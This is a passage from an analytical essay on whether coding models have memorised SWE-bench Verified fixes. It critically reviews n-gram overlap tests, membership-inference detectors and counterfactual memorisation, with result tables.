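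Liang and colleagues call n-gram similarity "a noisy indicator", because any working solution will share some text with the original. They therefore compare a model's overlap on SWE-bench Verified with its overlap on other sets of tasks. They also use the function as it stood before the bug fix as a second point of comparison:

difference = overlap with the repaired function − overlap with the buggy function

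A fix often changes only a few lines of a function, so a model that has memorised the old version will also score well against the new one. Subtracting the score against the old version removes most of the effect of the text the two versions share. A positive difference means the output is closer to the repaired code than to the original, which can happen because the model memorised the fix or derived the same fix from the issue.

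## What did the test find on SWE-bench?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Liang and colleagues couldn't look up which functions the companies' models had seen. They ran the same test on several sets of tasks and compared the scores. They call this differential testing, after a method that checks software without a known right output by running similar systems and looking for differences. They argue that if a model's overlap with the original code came from programming skill alone, it should be about the same on comparable tasks. A much higher overlap on SWE-bench Verified would point to memorisation.

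Liang and colleagues first released the study in June 2025, revised it in December, and published it in the industry track of ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference.

### The models and the task sets

The function-reproduction test covered eight models. Four were from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus) and four were from OpenAI (the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model). The newest came out in May 2025.

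Liang and colleagues prompted the model to discuss the issue and then write each missing function in full, including its signature. They limited the discussion and code together to 2,048 tokens, or 4,096 for o3-mini. They left the sampling settings at their defaults and used only tasks whose fixes change functions.

They drew the tasks from six sets. The sizes below are from before they removed tasks with other kinds of change.

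| Task set | Tasks | Where they come from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 Python projects | The benchmark under suspicion |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | Random sample of tasks not in Verified | Do models know the chosen 500 better than the others? |
| Newer issues | 344 | Django (183), SymPy (119) and scikit-learn (42), filed after the SWE-bench data ends | Do models know the old fixes better than the projects in general? |
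| Outside repositories | 155 | Earliest issues from pandas (123) and PyTorch (32) | Do models do as well on other popular projects? |
| RefactorBench | 39 | Handwritten instructions to restructure Python code | A different kind of task |
| C# set | 40 | Projects in the language C#, collected in the same way as SWE-bench | A different language |

The most important comparisons are with newer issues and outside repositories. A model that knows Django well but has never seen a particular fix should do about equally well on old and new Django issues. Better results on the old ones suggest instance-specific memorisation. Pandas, a data-table library, and PyTorch, a machine-learning library, are so widely used that any large training set almost certainly includes them. Liang and colleagues therefore infer that a model is unusually familiar with the SWE-bench projects if it does better on them than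 on these two.

### The overlaps

The next table gives each model's average 5-gram overlap with the repaired functions, from the June version of the study. The last column is the overlap on Verified divided by the overlap on the outside repositories.

| Model | Verified | Rest of SWE-bench | Newer issues | Outside repositories | RefactorBench | C# set | Verified ÷ outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
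| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.1% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 14.7% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.6% | 16.7% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 11.9% | 12.4% | 1.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.8% | 26.6% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 17.1% | 15.2% | 2.1 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35.0% | 28.9% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 14.1% | 10.6% | 8.1% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 11.2% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12.8% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 11.5% | 1.8 |
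| GPT-4.1 | 8.4% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 11.7% | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 10.3% | 1.4 |

The December revision lowers Claude 4 Opus's result on the outside repositories to 13.9%. The model's results on SWE-bench projects are almost unchanged, at 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench and 18.2% on newer issues.

The study's main result is that every model had a higher overlap on Verified than on newer issues from the same projects or on pandas and PyTorch. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap on Verified was nearly double that on newer issues.

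The model could have averaged 35% by scoring about 35% on every function or by copying a few and guessing at the others, so the average doesn't mean that it had memorised 35% of them. Suppose that Claude 4 Opus would score 18.3% on an average Verified function without recall, as it did on newer issues. Perfect copies of about a fifth of the functions would then be enough to raise the average to 35%. If the copies were imperfect, it would take more. A few complete copies could give the model whole solutions to benchmark tasks, while a slightly closer resemblance across all the functions might reflect only a familiar style.

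### Fixed code and buggy code

Claude 4 Opus had an overlap of 28.8% with the buggy functions in Verified and 35.0% with the repaired ones, so most of its overlap comes from text that the two versions share.

The next table gives the difference between the two overlaps in percentage points, with a plus sign where the answers were closer to the repaired code.

| Model | Verified | Rest of SWE-bench | Newer issues | Outside repositories |
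|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.7 | +1.9 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.1 | +1.2 | −2.3 | +2.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +4.7 | +3.6 | −1.7 | +2.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus | +6.2 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | +2.4 | −0.2 | −3.2 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | +2.2 | −0.2 | −3.3 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.8 | about 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| o3-mini | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

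On SWE-bench Verified, all eight models wrote code that was closer to the repaired version. On newer issues, six of the eight wrote code that was closer to the buggy version, even though the prompt contained the issue and asked them to resolve it. If the models had been working out the fixes from the issues, their code should have been closer to the repaired version on newer issues too. Recall explains the reversal, because most copies of the file that a model was trained on will contain the fix if the issue is old, but will still contain the bug if it is recent.

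This is the best evidence in the study that models remember particular fixes. The finding doesn't depend on Verified having clearer issues because developers screened them. Claude 4 Opus also drops from +4.0 on the rest of SWE-bench to −2.0 on the newer issues, and neither set went through that screening.

The differences are small, though, and they aren't specific to SWE-bench. All eight models were also closer to the repaired code on pandas and PyTorch, which aren't in the benchmark. Liang and colleagues took the earliest issues they could find from those two projects, so the fixes had been public for years. The sign of the difference seems to depend more on the age of a fix than on whether it is in SWE-bench. Models could have learned the old fixes from ordinary copies of the projects without seeing the benchmark's own files. That would still inflate a SWE-bench score, but keeping the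 benchmark's files out of the training data wouldn't prevent it.

### Naming the file and completing the patch

The study includes two other tests of memory. In one, the model sees only the issue and the repository's name, with no code or list of files, and has to name a file that the fix changes. Of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, with 76% correct. No model got above 53% on pandas and PyTorch. On newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, scores range from 43% to 59% in the study's chart, but from 50% to 68% in its text.

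Liang and colleagues found that the issue names the file in 135 of the 500 Verified tasks. When they excluded such tasks, o3's score fell to 71% on Verified and 46% on the outside repositories, so copying from the issue doesn't explain the gap.

Familiarity with the projects might explain much of the result. In one example from the study, a user reports that scikit-learn's `RidgeClassifierCV` class rejects the `store_cv_values` option. The user's sample code imports `linear_model`, and the correct answer is the file path `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. Anyone who knows how scikit-learn arranges its files could work that out without having seen the fix.

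The test also ranks models differently by how much they appear to remember. On Verified, o3-mini got 69% correct and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60%, but o3-mini's overlap in the function-reproduction test was only 3.6%, against 15.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perhaps o3-mini knows the layout of projects better than their code, or just writes in a style that shares few 5-grams with the original.

The other test, which Liang and colleagues added in the later version, gives a model the beginning of a passage from the solution and checks whether it continues the passage exactly. Depending on the model, the continuation matched on 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks in Verified. A task counted if the model matched just one of the patch's hunks, which are its separate blocks of changes. Some hunks are only a line or two long, and a competent programmer might well write the same line, so these exact matches may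 not be more convincing than an average overlap. Liang and colleagues ran the test only on Verified, so there is no figure for how often a model would match a short hunk it had never seen.

A stricter matching rule gives lower numbers. SWE-bench (2025), the benchmark's website, describes a check on patches that developers submitted to its leaderboard. A patch counted as an exact match only if it contained every hunk of the gold patch, ignoring comments. On average, 6.7% of the patches in a submission to Verified matched exactly, and the highest rate was 13%, excluding one faulty submission. The systems that produced these patches could usually read the repository, which should have made a match easier. The two percentages measure different things, but they show how much the matching rule can matter.

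### Other explanations for the gap

Liang and colleagues' prompt includes the function's name, the issue and the rest of the file, which often give a model enough information to write a reasonable version of the function. This contradicts their claim, which is part of their case for memorisation, that "function specification is unavailable" and that success therefore requires earlier exposure to the code.

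The comparison between task sets is meant to deal with this problem. Models get a file and a task description in every set, so the clues alone shouldn't favour Verified. But this is true only if the clues are about equally useful in every set, and in some they plainly aren't. The average issue in Verified is 451 tokens long, while the average instruction in RefactorBench is under 15, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge makes RefactorBench harder. The C# set is a better match, with issues averaging 586 tokens and projects about the same size as those in Verified. The paper gives no such figures for pandas and PyTorch, which are the more important comparison.

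#### Verified and the rest of SWE-bench

Liang and colleagues interpret the drop from Verified to the rest of SWE-bench as a sign that models have memorised the curated solutions in particular. The drop is less than two percentage points for six of the eight models, 3.5 points for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and 6.1 points for Claude 4 Opus.

The result for GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' explanation. OpenAI released Verified in August 2024, three months after that version of the model, so the training data can't have included discussions or copies of the 500 chosen tasks as a set. But the model's overlap on Verified was 1.33 times its overlap on the rest of SWE-bench, a larger ratio than the 1.21 for Claude 4 Opus. Something about the tasks probably produced at least part of the gap. The screening for Verified removed vague issues, and a clear issue makes it easier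 to write the expected code. The developers who did the screening weren't choosing the best solutions, contrary to what Liang and colleagues' account suggests.

#### The C# results

GPT-4.1 and o3-mini had their highest overlap on the C# set, not on Verified. The difference was large for o3-mini, which had 10.3% overlap on the C# set and 3.6% on Verified. A more likely explanation than memorisation is that C# code contains more fixed phrasing, so two programmers share more five-token sequences by chance. The set is also small, so one long function with many stock phrases could move the average. The reasoning that Liang and colleagues apply to Verified would instead imply that o3-mini memorised the C# projects far better than Django or SymPy.

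Whatever the cause, the C# results show that overlap can nearly triple for reasons unrelated to SWE-bench. Overlap probably varies less between Python projects than between languages, but nobody has measured how much it would vary between projects for a model that had seen none of the code. Control models could provide that baseline.

#### Newer models and ratios

The overlap on Verified rises from one Claude model to the next, from 15.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 35.0% for Claude 4 Opus. The overlap on pandas and PyTorch also doubled, from 8.5% to 17.7%, so the rise on Verified doesn't by itself show that the newer models have memorised much more of the benchmark. They write code that is closer to the original almost everywhere, either because they remember more code in general or because they are better at picking up a project's style from the file.

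The ratio of overlap on Verified to overlap on the outside repositories separates this general rise from any rise specific to Verified. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, that ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.0 in the June figures and from about 2.0 to 2.5 in the December figures. If Claude 4 Opus had kept the older model's ratio, its overlap on Verified would have been about 31% on the June figures and 28% on the December ones. So roughly 4 to 7 points of the 20-point increase are specific to Verified, depending heavily on which version of the outside results is right.

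The 2024 models already had a ratio of about 1.8. This could be because all of them memorised the code or because functions in Verified are easier to predict than functions in pandas and PyTorch, and the ratio doesn't show which.

#### The age of the code

The newer issues were written after SWE-bench was collected, but not necessarily after every model was trained. SWE-bench came out in 2023 and Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, so the training data of Claude 4 Opus could easily include an issue from early 2024 and its fix. GPT-4o is less likely to have been trained on them. A set of tasks that is mostly new to one model may therefore be partly in another's training data.

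This flaw probably makes the study's result look weaker than it should. If Claude 4 Opus had seen some of the newer fixes, its overlap on them would be higher than on unseen code, which would shrink the gap with Verified. A better test would sort the issues by date and check whether a model's overlap is lower on those from after its training data ends.

The pandas and PyTorch issues have the opposite problem. They are the earliest that Liang and colleagues could find, and both projects have changed a great deal since. A function from one of the first pull requests may have vanished from the current code, so a model trained mainly on recent copies would have had little chance to learn it. File paths may also have changed, and an answer counts only if it matches the path at the time of the fix. The tested versions of the functions may therefore not be common in the training data, even if pandas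 and PyTorch are.

#### What the consistency of the pattern shows

Liang and colleagues' broadest reply to such doubts is that models from two companies, with different training data, all did better on the SWE-bench projects than on pandas and PyTorch. One company's carelessness with its training data is therefore unlikely to explain the result. A difference in the tasks could still explain it, because that would affect every model in the same way.

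The paper's abstract suggests that progress on Verified "may be partially driven by memorization", which the data support. The results section goes much further and describes apparent programming ability as "largely an artifact" of exposure to the chosen solutions. None of the three tests runs the model's code or checks whether models solve the tasks with the highest overlap. The tests therefore don't show what share of a model's score on Verified depends on recall, and a model that remembers a function may have been able to fix it without remembering it.

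### Tests on later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full function-reproduction comparison on models released in 2026. Several researchers have used related tests on newer models, and most also find signs of recall on SWE-bench Verified.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran the closest repetition of the file-naming test in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* They asked two Claude models to find the relevant files from the issue alone, and then from the issue plus a list of file paths. The models again did better on Verified than on the comparison sets, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench, which are also collections of bugs from public projects. With these comparison sets, the result no longer depends on the early history of pandas and PyTorch, but it still doesn't distinguish knowledge of a project's layout from knowledge of a fix.

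OpenAI's audit of February 2026 looked for recall much more aggressively. It gave GPT-5 the gold patch and the tests for each Verified task, then 15 turns to elicit details from another model, adjusting its approach along the way. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced a fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced both changed lines of a Django patch that stops usernames from ending in a line break.

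Two of OpenAI's striking examples are less clear than they first appear. GPT-5.2 recalled the new condition in the Django login fix, `if username is None or password is None`, and OpenAI describes the output as the exact gold patch. But the model put the condition at the top of the function, while the real patch puts it after the code that looks for a username under another field name, so the recalled version would reject some valid logins. Claude Opus 4.5 also quoted the four lines of code below the Astropy comment. The gold patch deletes the comment and the code, so both were in the repository before the fix. Quoting them proves that the model remembers the old file but doesn't show whether it also knows the fix.

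OpenAI reports no rate for Verified, so the audit can't show how common such recall is. It does allow a rough comparison with SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of tasks that OpenAI recommended as a replacement. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' main result, without relying on 5-gram counts.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 another way, based on the idea that a memorised fix should come out the same every time, while one the model works out should vary. Song gave the model nine Verified tasks, five times each in separate sessions. For the Django login fix and the username fix, the five answers for each were identical and almost exactly matched the gold patch. The model gave them within six seconds and without any analysis, and the patches applied cleanly although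 it hadn't seen the repository.

On the Astropy task from OpenAI's audit, however, Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the problem each time and wrote varied patches that bore little resemblance to the gold patch. An earlier Claude model had quoted the old code from that task's file, but Opus 4.6 showed no sign of having memorised the fix. On another Astropy task, it gave nearly the same answer five times, but that answer was unlike the gold patch, so repetition alone does not prove that a model has memorised the official solution. Both Django fixes change only two lines, and a model could write a short, obvious fix the same way every time without having memorised it. Nine tasks are too few to support Song's suggestion that models either recall a fix completely or not at all.

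*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a larger experiment. Human experts split each Verified issue into small pieces, ordered from general to specific, and showed them to a model one round at a time. The model began with the task's identifier and a few pieces, and had no access to the code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained details of the task that the prompt hadn't yet revealed. Every model tested gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and gave details from the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

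The lower figure is more relevant to function reproduction. A model given half of a bug report can often predict the rest, especially for a familiar project, so the 65% probably reflects a good deal of inference. Details of a patch are harder to predict, but the identifier includes the project's name and the issue may strongly suggest a particular fix. Measuring the share of correct answers due to chance or inference would require running the same procedure on issues that couldn't have been in the models' training data.

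The differences between companies persisted in 2026, when Ding and colleagues compared generated codebases with the public originals. Claude models again had the highest overlap, while eight other models had no task above 50% containment. *SWE Atlas* reports that the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe a search for signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and that Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

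## Does masking detect code known to be in the training data?

Liang and colleagues had to infer what the OpenAI and Anthropic models were trained on. Some developers of open models publish their training data, so a tester can look up which files it includes. The tester can then run a detection test on those files and on others from outside the training set, and count how many training files the test detects and how many other files it wrongly flags. Both counts are necessary because a test that flags everything will detect every training file.

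Testing whether code was in the training data is called membership inference, and it requires less of a model than function reproduction does. A model that can't reproduce any function in a file may still fill in small masked gaps in that file unusually well. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) describes membership inference as a weaker privacy violation than memorisation.

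### Masking names, comments and strings

Majdinasab and colleagues built TraWiC, a detector that hides one element of a source file at a time and has the model fill the gap from the rest of the file (fill-in-the-middle). The hidden element can be a variable name, function name, class name, string (quoted text inside a program), comment or docstring. Predicted names must match the original exactly. Strings, comments and docstrings can be worded in many ways, so TraWiC accepts a partial match for them, based on edit distance.

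TraWiC then calculates the share of matches for each kind of element. In the paper's sample file, the model restored all the function names, 66% of the comments and 8% of the variable names. A classifier, trained on files known to be in or out of the model's training data, uses the six shares to predict whether the model was trained on the file.

The main tests used SantaCoder, a small coding model trained on The Stack, a public collection of code from GitHub. Majdinasab and colleagues took 9,409 Python files from The Stack, of which 1,866 weren't in SantaCoder's training data. The training data of Llama-2 and Mistral 7B isn't public, so the researchers collected 51 repositories that appeared after the models' release. They fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on 25 and held back the other 26. In all, the study covers over 10,700 files from 314 projects.

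According to the abstract, TraWiC can detect 83.87% of the code used to train a model, against 47.64% for NiCad, a tool that searches for copied code. The results tables show that both figures are actually accuracies, meaning the share of all files, seen and unseen, that the tool classified correctly. The detection rates are different:

| Result on SantaCoder | TraWiC | NiCad |
|---|---|---|
| Seen files detected (sensitivity) | 89.1% | 41.9% |
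| Unseen files wrongly flagged (false alarms) | 28.4% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy | 83.87% | 47.64% |
| Accuracy of answering "seen" every time | about 70% | about 81% |

The last row follows from the other three, which together imply what share of each tool's test files SantaCoder had seen. TraWiC is about 14 points more accurate than a tool that always answers "seen", while NiCad is far less accurate than such a tool. A flag from TraWiC has a likelihood ratio of about 3, using the same measure as for `check_card`. It would raise a prior of 20% to 44%, which is enough to justify investigating but is weak evidence for an accusation.

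The comparison also puts NiCad at a disadvantage. SantaCoder received the first half of a function or class and wrote the rest. NiCad then searched for the generated code in a random sample of the training projects, which covered 9% of them in its best run. If SantaCoder perfectly reproduced a function from a project outside the sample, NiCad could not find the original. The comparison therefore doesn't show that masking small elements detects more than function reproduction would.

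Majdinasab and colleagues also classified whole projects, and report a detection rate of up to 99.19%. At that setting, TraWiC flagged a project as seen if it had flagged enough of its files, and it flagged almost every project, including 97% of the unseen ones.

#### Comments as a giveaway

Another problem is that the version of SantaCoder in the study was trained only on files with a comment-to-code ratio between 1% and 80%, so the unseen files in the test include many with almost no comments. A model can't restore comments that aren't there, so the classifier could learn that a file with no comment matches is probably unseen, without measuring memory.

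The test is also harder because Majdinasab and colleagues chose projects likely to have some files inside the training data and some outside. SantaCoder would often have been trained on other files from the same project, which could help it restore names and comments in a file outside its training data. This may explain some of the 28.4% false alarms.

The tests on Llama-2 and Mistral avoid the problem with comments because all the files came from the same group of new repositories. TraWiC detected 84% of the seen files for Llama-2 and 88% for Mistral, with false-alarm rates of 18% and 15%. However, the models were fine-tuned for three passes on filling the same kind of gap that TraWiC uses with the original names and comments, which leaves a much stronger trace than ordinary training.

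#### What happens when the code is disguised

A developer could disguise code before training on it, for instance by renaming variables and deleting comments. Majdinasab and colleagues simulated the effect by ignoring some of the matches at random, rather than by training a model on disguised code. With half of the matches ignored, TraWiC still classified 73% of the SantaCoder files correctly, but false alarms rose to 38%. With 90% ignored, accuracy fell to 51%.

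Ignoring 90% of the matches on names alone left accuracy at 69%, while doing the same for strings, comments and docstrings reduced it to 52%. This is consistent with text written for people being harder to guess than code, but also with the classifier relying on how many comments a file had.

#### Small gaps or whole functions

Small gaps are useful for detection because one file provides dozens of separate questions, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the next, as it can when a model rewrites a whole function. They also test the exact wording of comments and strings, which a test that scores only a function's logic ignores.

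The disadvantage of masking is that many small elements are easy to guess. Majdinasab and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two developers have only a 6.9% chance of choosing the same name for the same variable, but a model that can see the surrounding code does much better. When SantaCoder failed to produce a name exactly, its answer contained the right variable name about 61% of the time, usually with extra tokens around it. The figure was the same for seen and unseen files, so it is not evidence that the model was trained on a file, although the paper presents it as evidence. Class names were more informative, appearing in 11% of these answers for seen files and 5% for unseen ones.

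Tests with small gaps also show little about whether a model remembers how the code works. A model could restore every name in a pricing function without knowing the formula. Even a reliable TraWiC result on a Django file would not show whether the model could recall a particular bug fix.

### Measuring how predictable the code is

Majdinasab and colleagues checked whether the model's answer was right, but an open model also gives a probability for every token, including those it wouldn't have chosen. Ramos and colleagues used these probabilities to look for memorised bug fixes. Their main measure is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of how surprising each token is to the model:

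NLL = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the real text, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the second token given the first, and so on. A value of 0 would mean that the model assigned every token a probability of 1.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short piece of code probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, and the last token is an arbitrary number such as 7.35. The average NLL is 1.64. If the model has memorised the number and gives it a probability of 0.9, the average falls to 0.14. One arbitrary token can dominate the score for a short passage, but routine tokens dilute its effect in a longer one. Li, Chen and colleagues address this in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* with SynPrune, a detector designed around the syntax of code.

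#### An old benchmark and an old model

Ramos and colleagues first checked whether The Stack contains the repositories behind several benchmarks of real bugs. It contains 80% of those behind Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs first released in 2014, and, depending on the version, between 83% and 92% of those behind SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. A model trained on The Stack was therefore probably trained on code from these projects, but its training data may not include a particular fix, which may have been made after the data was collected.

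They then measured the NLL of the repaired files. The clearest result came from codegen-multi, an open model with 6 billion parameters and training data up to 2022. Its NLL on Defects4J was 0.15, which means it typically gave each correct token a probability of about 86%. On Java repositories from 2024, its NLL was 5.63 times as high, which lowers that probability to about 43%.

The model's output supports the same conclusion. Given the first part of a function from a Defects4J fix, codegen-multi reproduced the next 12 lines exactly, including the comment "assume 3 matches" and another about a limit of 20%. Exact comments like these are much better evidence than the average.

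Codegen-multi also had an unusually low NLL on SWE-bench Lite, at 0.38, although its training data ends before the benchmark came out. The benchmark's fixes date from as early as 2017, so the model could have learned them from the projects, as with the old pandas and PyTorch fixes in Liang and colleagues' study.

#### How much unseen code a model can guess

Codegen-multi's 5-gram accuracy, the rate at which it correctly predicts the next five tokens, was 82% on Defects4J. The models averaged 47% to 48% on new repositories, so they could predict nearly half of the five-token sequences in code they had probably never seen.

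The test returns the model to the true text after every attempt, so this result doesn't mean the model could rewrite half of an unseen function word for word. A function of 60 tokens contains 12 consecutive five-token stretches. If each were an independent guess with a 48% chance of success, the model would get all 12 right about once in 6,700 attempts. At 82%, it would do so about once in 11. Real guesses aren't independent, since easy stretches tend to cluster, but the calculation shows why free rewriting can separate memorised code from predictable code much more sharply than masking does.

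Newer models showed much smaller differences. The NLL of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on GitBug-Java, a 2023 benchmark meant to avoid contamination, was 1.27 times its NLL on Defects4J, compared with 3.82 times for codegen-multi. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's much larger training set, which makes any one file less important. But a model that has learned to predict new code well will also show a smaller difference, even if it remembers as much of the old code.

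### Newer detectors

*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison. It compares nine detectors across eight coding models, with results updated in 2026. The dataset has 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half come from public training collections, including The Stack. The other half come from popular GitHub repositories and commits dated after the start of 2024, by which time all eight models had been released.

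The main measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen seen function than to a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking the Python functions by perplexity, which gives the same order as ranking them by NLL, had an average AUC of 0.612. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen functions, perplexity detected only 10.6% of the seen ones.

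More elaborate scores mostly did no better. One approach, which averages only the least probable tokens in the hope that these are the arbitrary details a model must have memorised, scored 0.604 to 0.608. Li and colleagues suggest a reason specific to code: a variable name is hard to predict where it first appears, whether or not the model has seen the function. Much of the score therefore comes from tokens that don't help separate functions the model has seen from those it hasn't.

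#### Changing the prompt

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, try to separate recall from good guessing by changing the prompt. They make 11 altered versions of the code before a gap without changing what the program does, for example by renaming a variable or adding a loop that never runs. If the model has memorised the continuation, it should keep writing much the same code. A classifier uses how closely the answers match the original code and how much they vary.

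For Code Llama 7B, masking achieved an AUC of 0.95 on APPS, a set of programming problems, and 0.97 on the smaller HumanEval. Checking for an exact match with the original solution, which is closer to a function-reproduction test, performed far worse. On APPS it flagged 56% of the seen solutions and 58% of the unseen ones. The high rate on unseen solutions suggests that many completions were short or routine.

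When Li and colleagues applied the same method to code from ordinary training, its average AUC was only 0.565. Differences in training probably explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned their model for five passes over a few thousand solutions at most, and gave the classifier a fifth of those solutions as examples. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main collection of text, the model is usually trained on each file only once, among billions of others. A detector that works on fine-tuned models may help a company check whether a contractor fine-tuned a model on the company's private code, but it provides little evidence of whether GPT or Claude was pretrained on a file from Django.

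#### Rewriting the training code

A developer who wanted to avoid detection could rewrite the code before training on it. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, tested 23 kinds of rewriting on Java, including renaming variables and turning one kind of loop into another. They fine-tuned eight models on the original or rewritten files, then tested whether the original files could be detected as training data.

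Replacing variable names with random strings had the largest effect. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, it lowered the AUC of an NLL-based detector from 0.954 to 0.852, while the model's accuracy at code completion fell by only 0.63 percentage points. The developer would lose very little accuracy by renaming the variables, but would still face a good chance of detection, because the model had evidently retained much that didn't depend on the names.

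Applying all 23 rewrites together lowered that AUC by only 2.8 points, compared with 10.2 for renaming alone. On three of the eight models, however, the combination had a larger effect than any single rewrite. Yang and colleagues also report that renaming lowered the AUC by only about one point for each of the two models with 7 billion parameters. These models were trained for two passes over the data and the DeepSeek model for three, so the smaller drop may not be due to their size.

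Li and colleagues kept the models fixed and rewrote the functions they were testing for. When they renamed identifiers in the seen functions only, the AUC of perplexity for StarCoder2-7B fell from 0.608 to 0.548. Rewriting statements took it below 0.5, which means that the detector more often gave the higher score to the unseen function. Much of the fall came from comparing awkwardly rewritten code with natural code, so it does not prove that the model had memorised only the exact text. When they applied the same changes to seen and unseen functions alike, reformatting and renaming made little difference to the AUC.

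*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who controls part of the training data can also make membership tests unreliable by poisoning it, even if close variants of a text count as part of the training set.

### When age or style gives the answer away

In many of these studies, the code known to be in the training data is older than the code used for comparison. Testers choose new code for the comparison because a model can't have trained on something written after its release. But new code also uses new libraries and names, which are harder for a model to predict than old ones, whether or not it has memorised any particular file. A detector can therefore appear to recognise training data when it is only distinguishing older code from newer code.

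Li and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the date of the 600 unseen functions, keeping the same eight models and 600 seen functions. ReCaLL, the detector with the best overall results in their study, measures how much a function's NLL changes when other unseen code comes before it.

| Unseen functions from | AUC of perplexity | AUC of ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| Original set (after the start of 2024) | 0.578 | 0.786 |
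| Late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.679 |
| January to July 2026 | 0.738 | 0.730 |

Perplexity looks like a fairly useful detector when the unseen code is from 2026, but it is only a little better than chance with the original unseen set. The models' memory of the seen functions can't have changed between the two tests, so the improvement must come from the change in unseen code.

ReCaLL's high scores may have a similar cause. The unseen code it places before each function comes from the same period as the unseen functions in the test, and shares some longer token sequences with them but none with the seen functions. This code may therefore make the unseen functions easier to predict only because they resemble it. Taking the added code from other repositories barely changed the AUC (0.829 instead of 0.830), but those repositories were equally new.

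In the same study, perplexity had its highest AUCs, about 0.65, on the two CodeLlama models, the ones whose public documentation doesn't confirm that the "seen" functions were in the training data. CodeLlama may well have trained on the same GitHub code, but the detector would produce much the same result if it were only separating older code from newer code.

The same doubt applies to Ramos and colleagues' comparison between Defects4J and repositories from 2024. They acknowledge that the new repositories may differ in kind from the models' training data. This is unlikely to explain codegen-multi's exact reproduction of comments, but it could explain some of the smaller NLL differences for other models.

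It also weakens one of Liang and colleagues' comparisons. Their models had lower overlap on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on Verified, but part of that drop could be because newer code is harder to predict. Their comparison of buggy and repaired versions is much less vulnerable to this problem, since both versions come from the same function and usually differ by only a few lines.

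A random split prevents systematic differences in age or style between seen and unseen solutions. For the HumanEval test, Jiang and colleagues trained on a random half of the 164 problems and held out the rest. Only someone who trains the model can do this. Outsiders testing a finished commercial model need either unseen code that closely resembles the seen code, or a control model that has not seen the code and can be used to measure how much of it is predictable.

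## How can recall be told apart from good guessing?

The most direct method is to give the same prompt to a control model that hasn't trained on the code and see whether it writes the function too. A control that differs from the tested model only in this way is hard to find.

### Training with and without one example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a definition. Take a random subset S of the training data, train a model on it, and write M(S, x) for that model's score on an example x. The counterfactual memorisation of x is

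mem(x) = E[M(S, x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(S, x) | x ∉ S]

E stands for an average over many subsets and training runs. The first average covers the subsets that include x, and the second covers those that leave it out. A single run of each kind isn't enough because training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data will differ.

In the library program from earlier, the score is the chance that a model writes the function correctly. The invented chances for `due_date` were 84% with exposure and 80% without, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.04. For `check_card` they were 10% and almost zero, which gives about 0.10. The easy function, `due_date`, has lower counterfactual memorisation even though models reproduce it far more often.

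To estimate the averages, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of the other 300 or so. They scored each model on a document by the share of tokens it predicted correctly. A press announcement typed in capitals had a counterfactual memorisation of 0.65. A stock-market article written from a template had 0.04, because models that had not trained on it had trained on near-copies.

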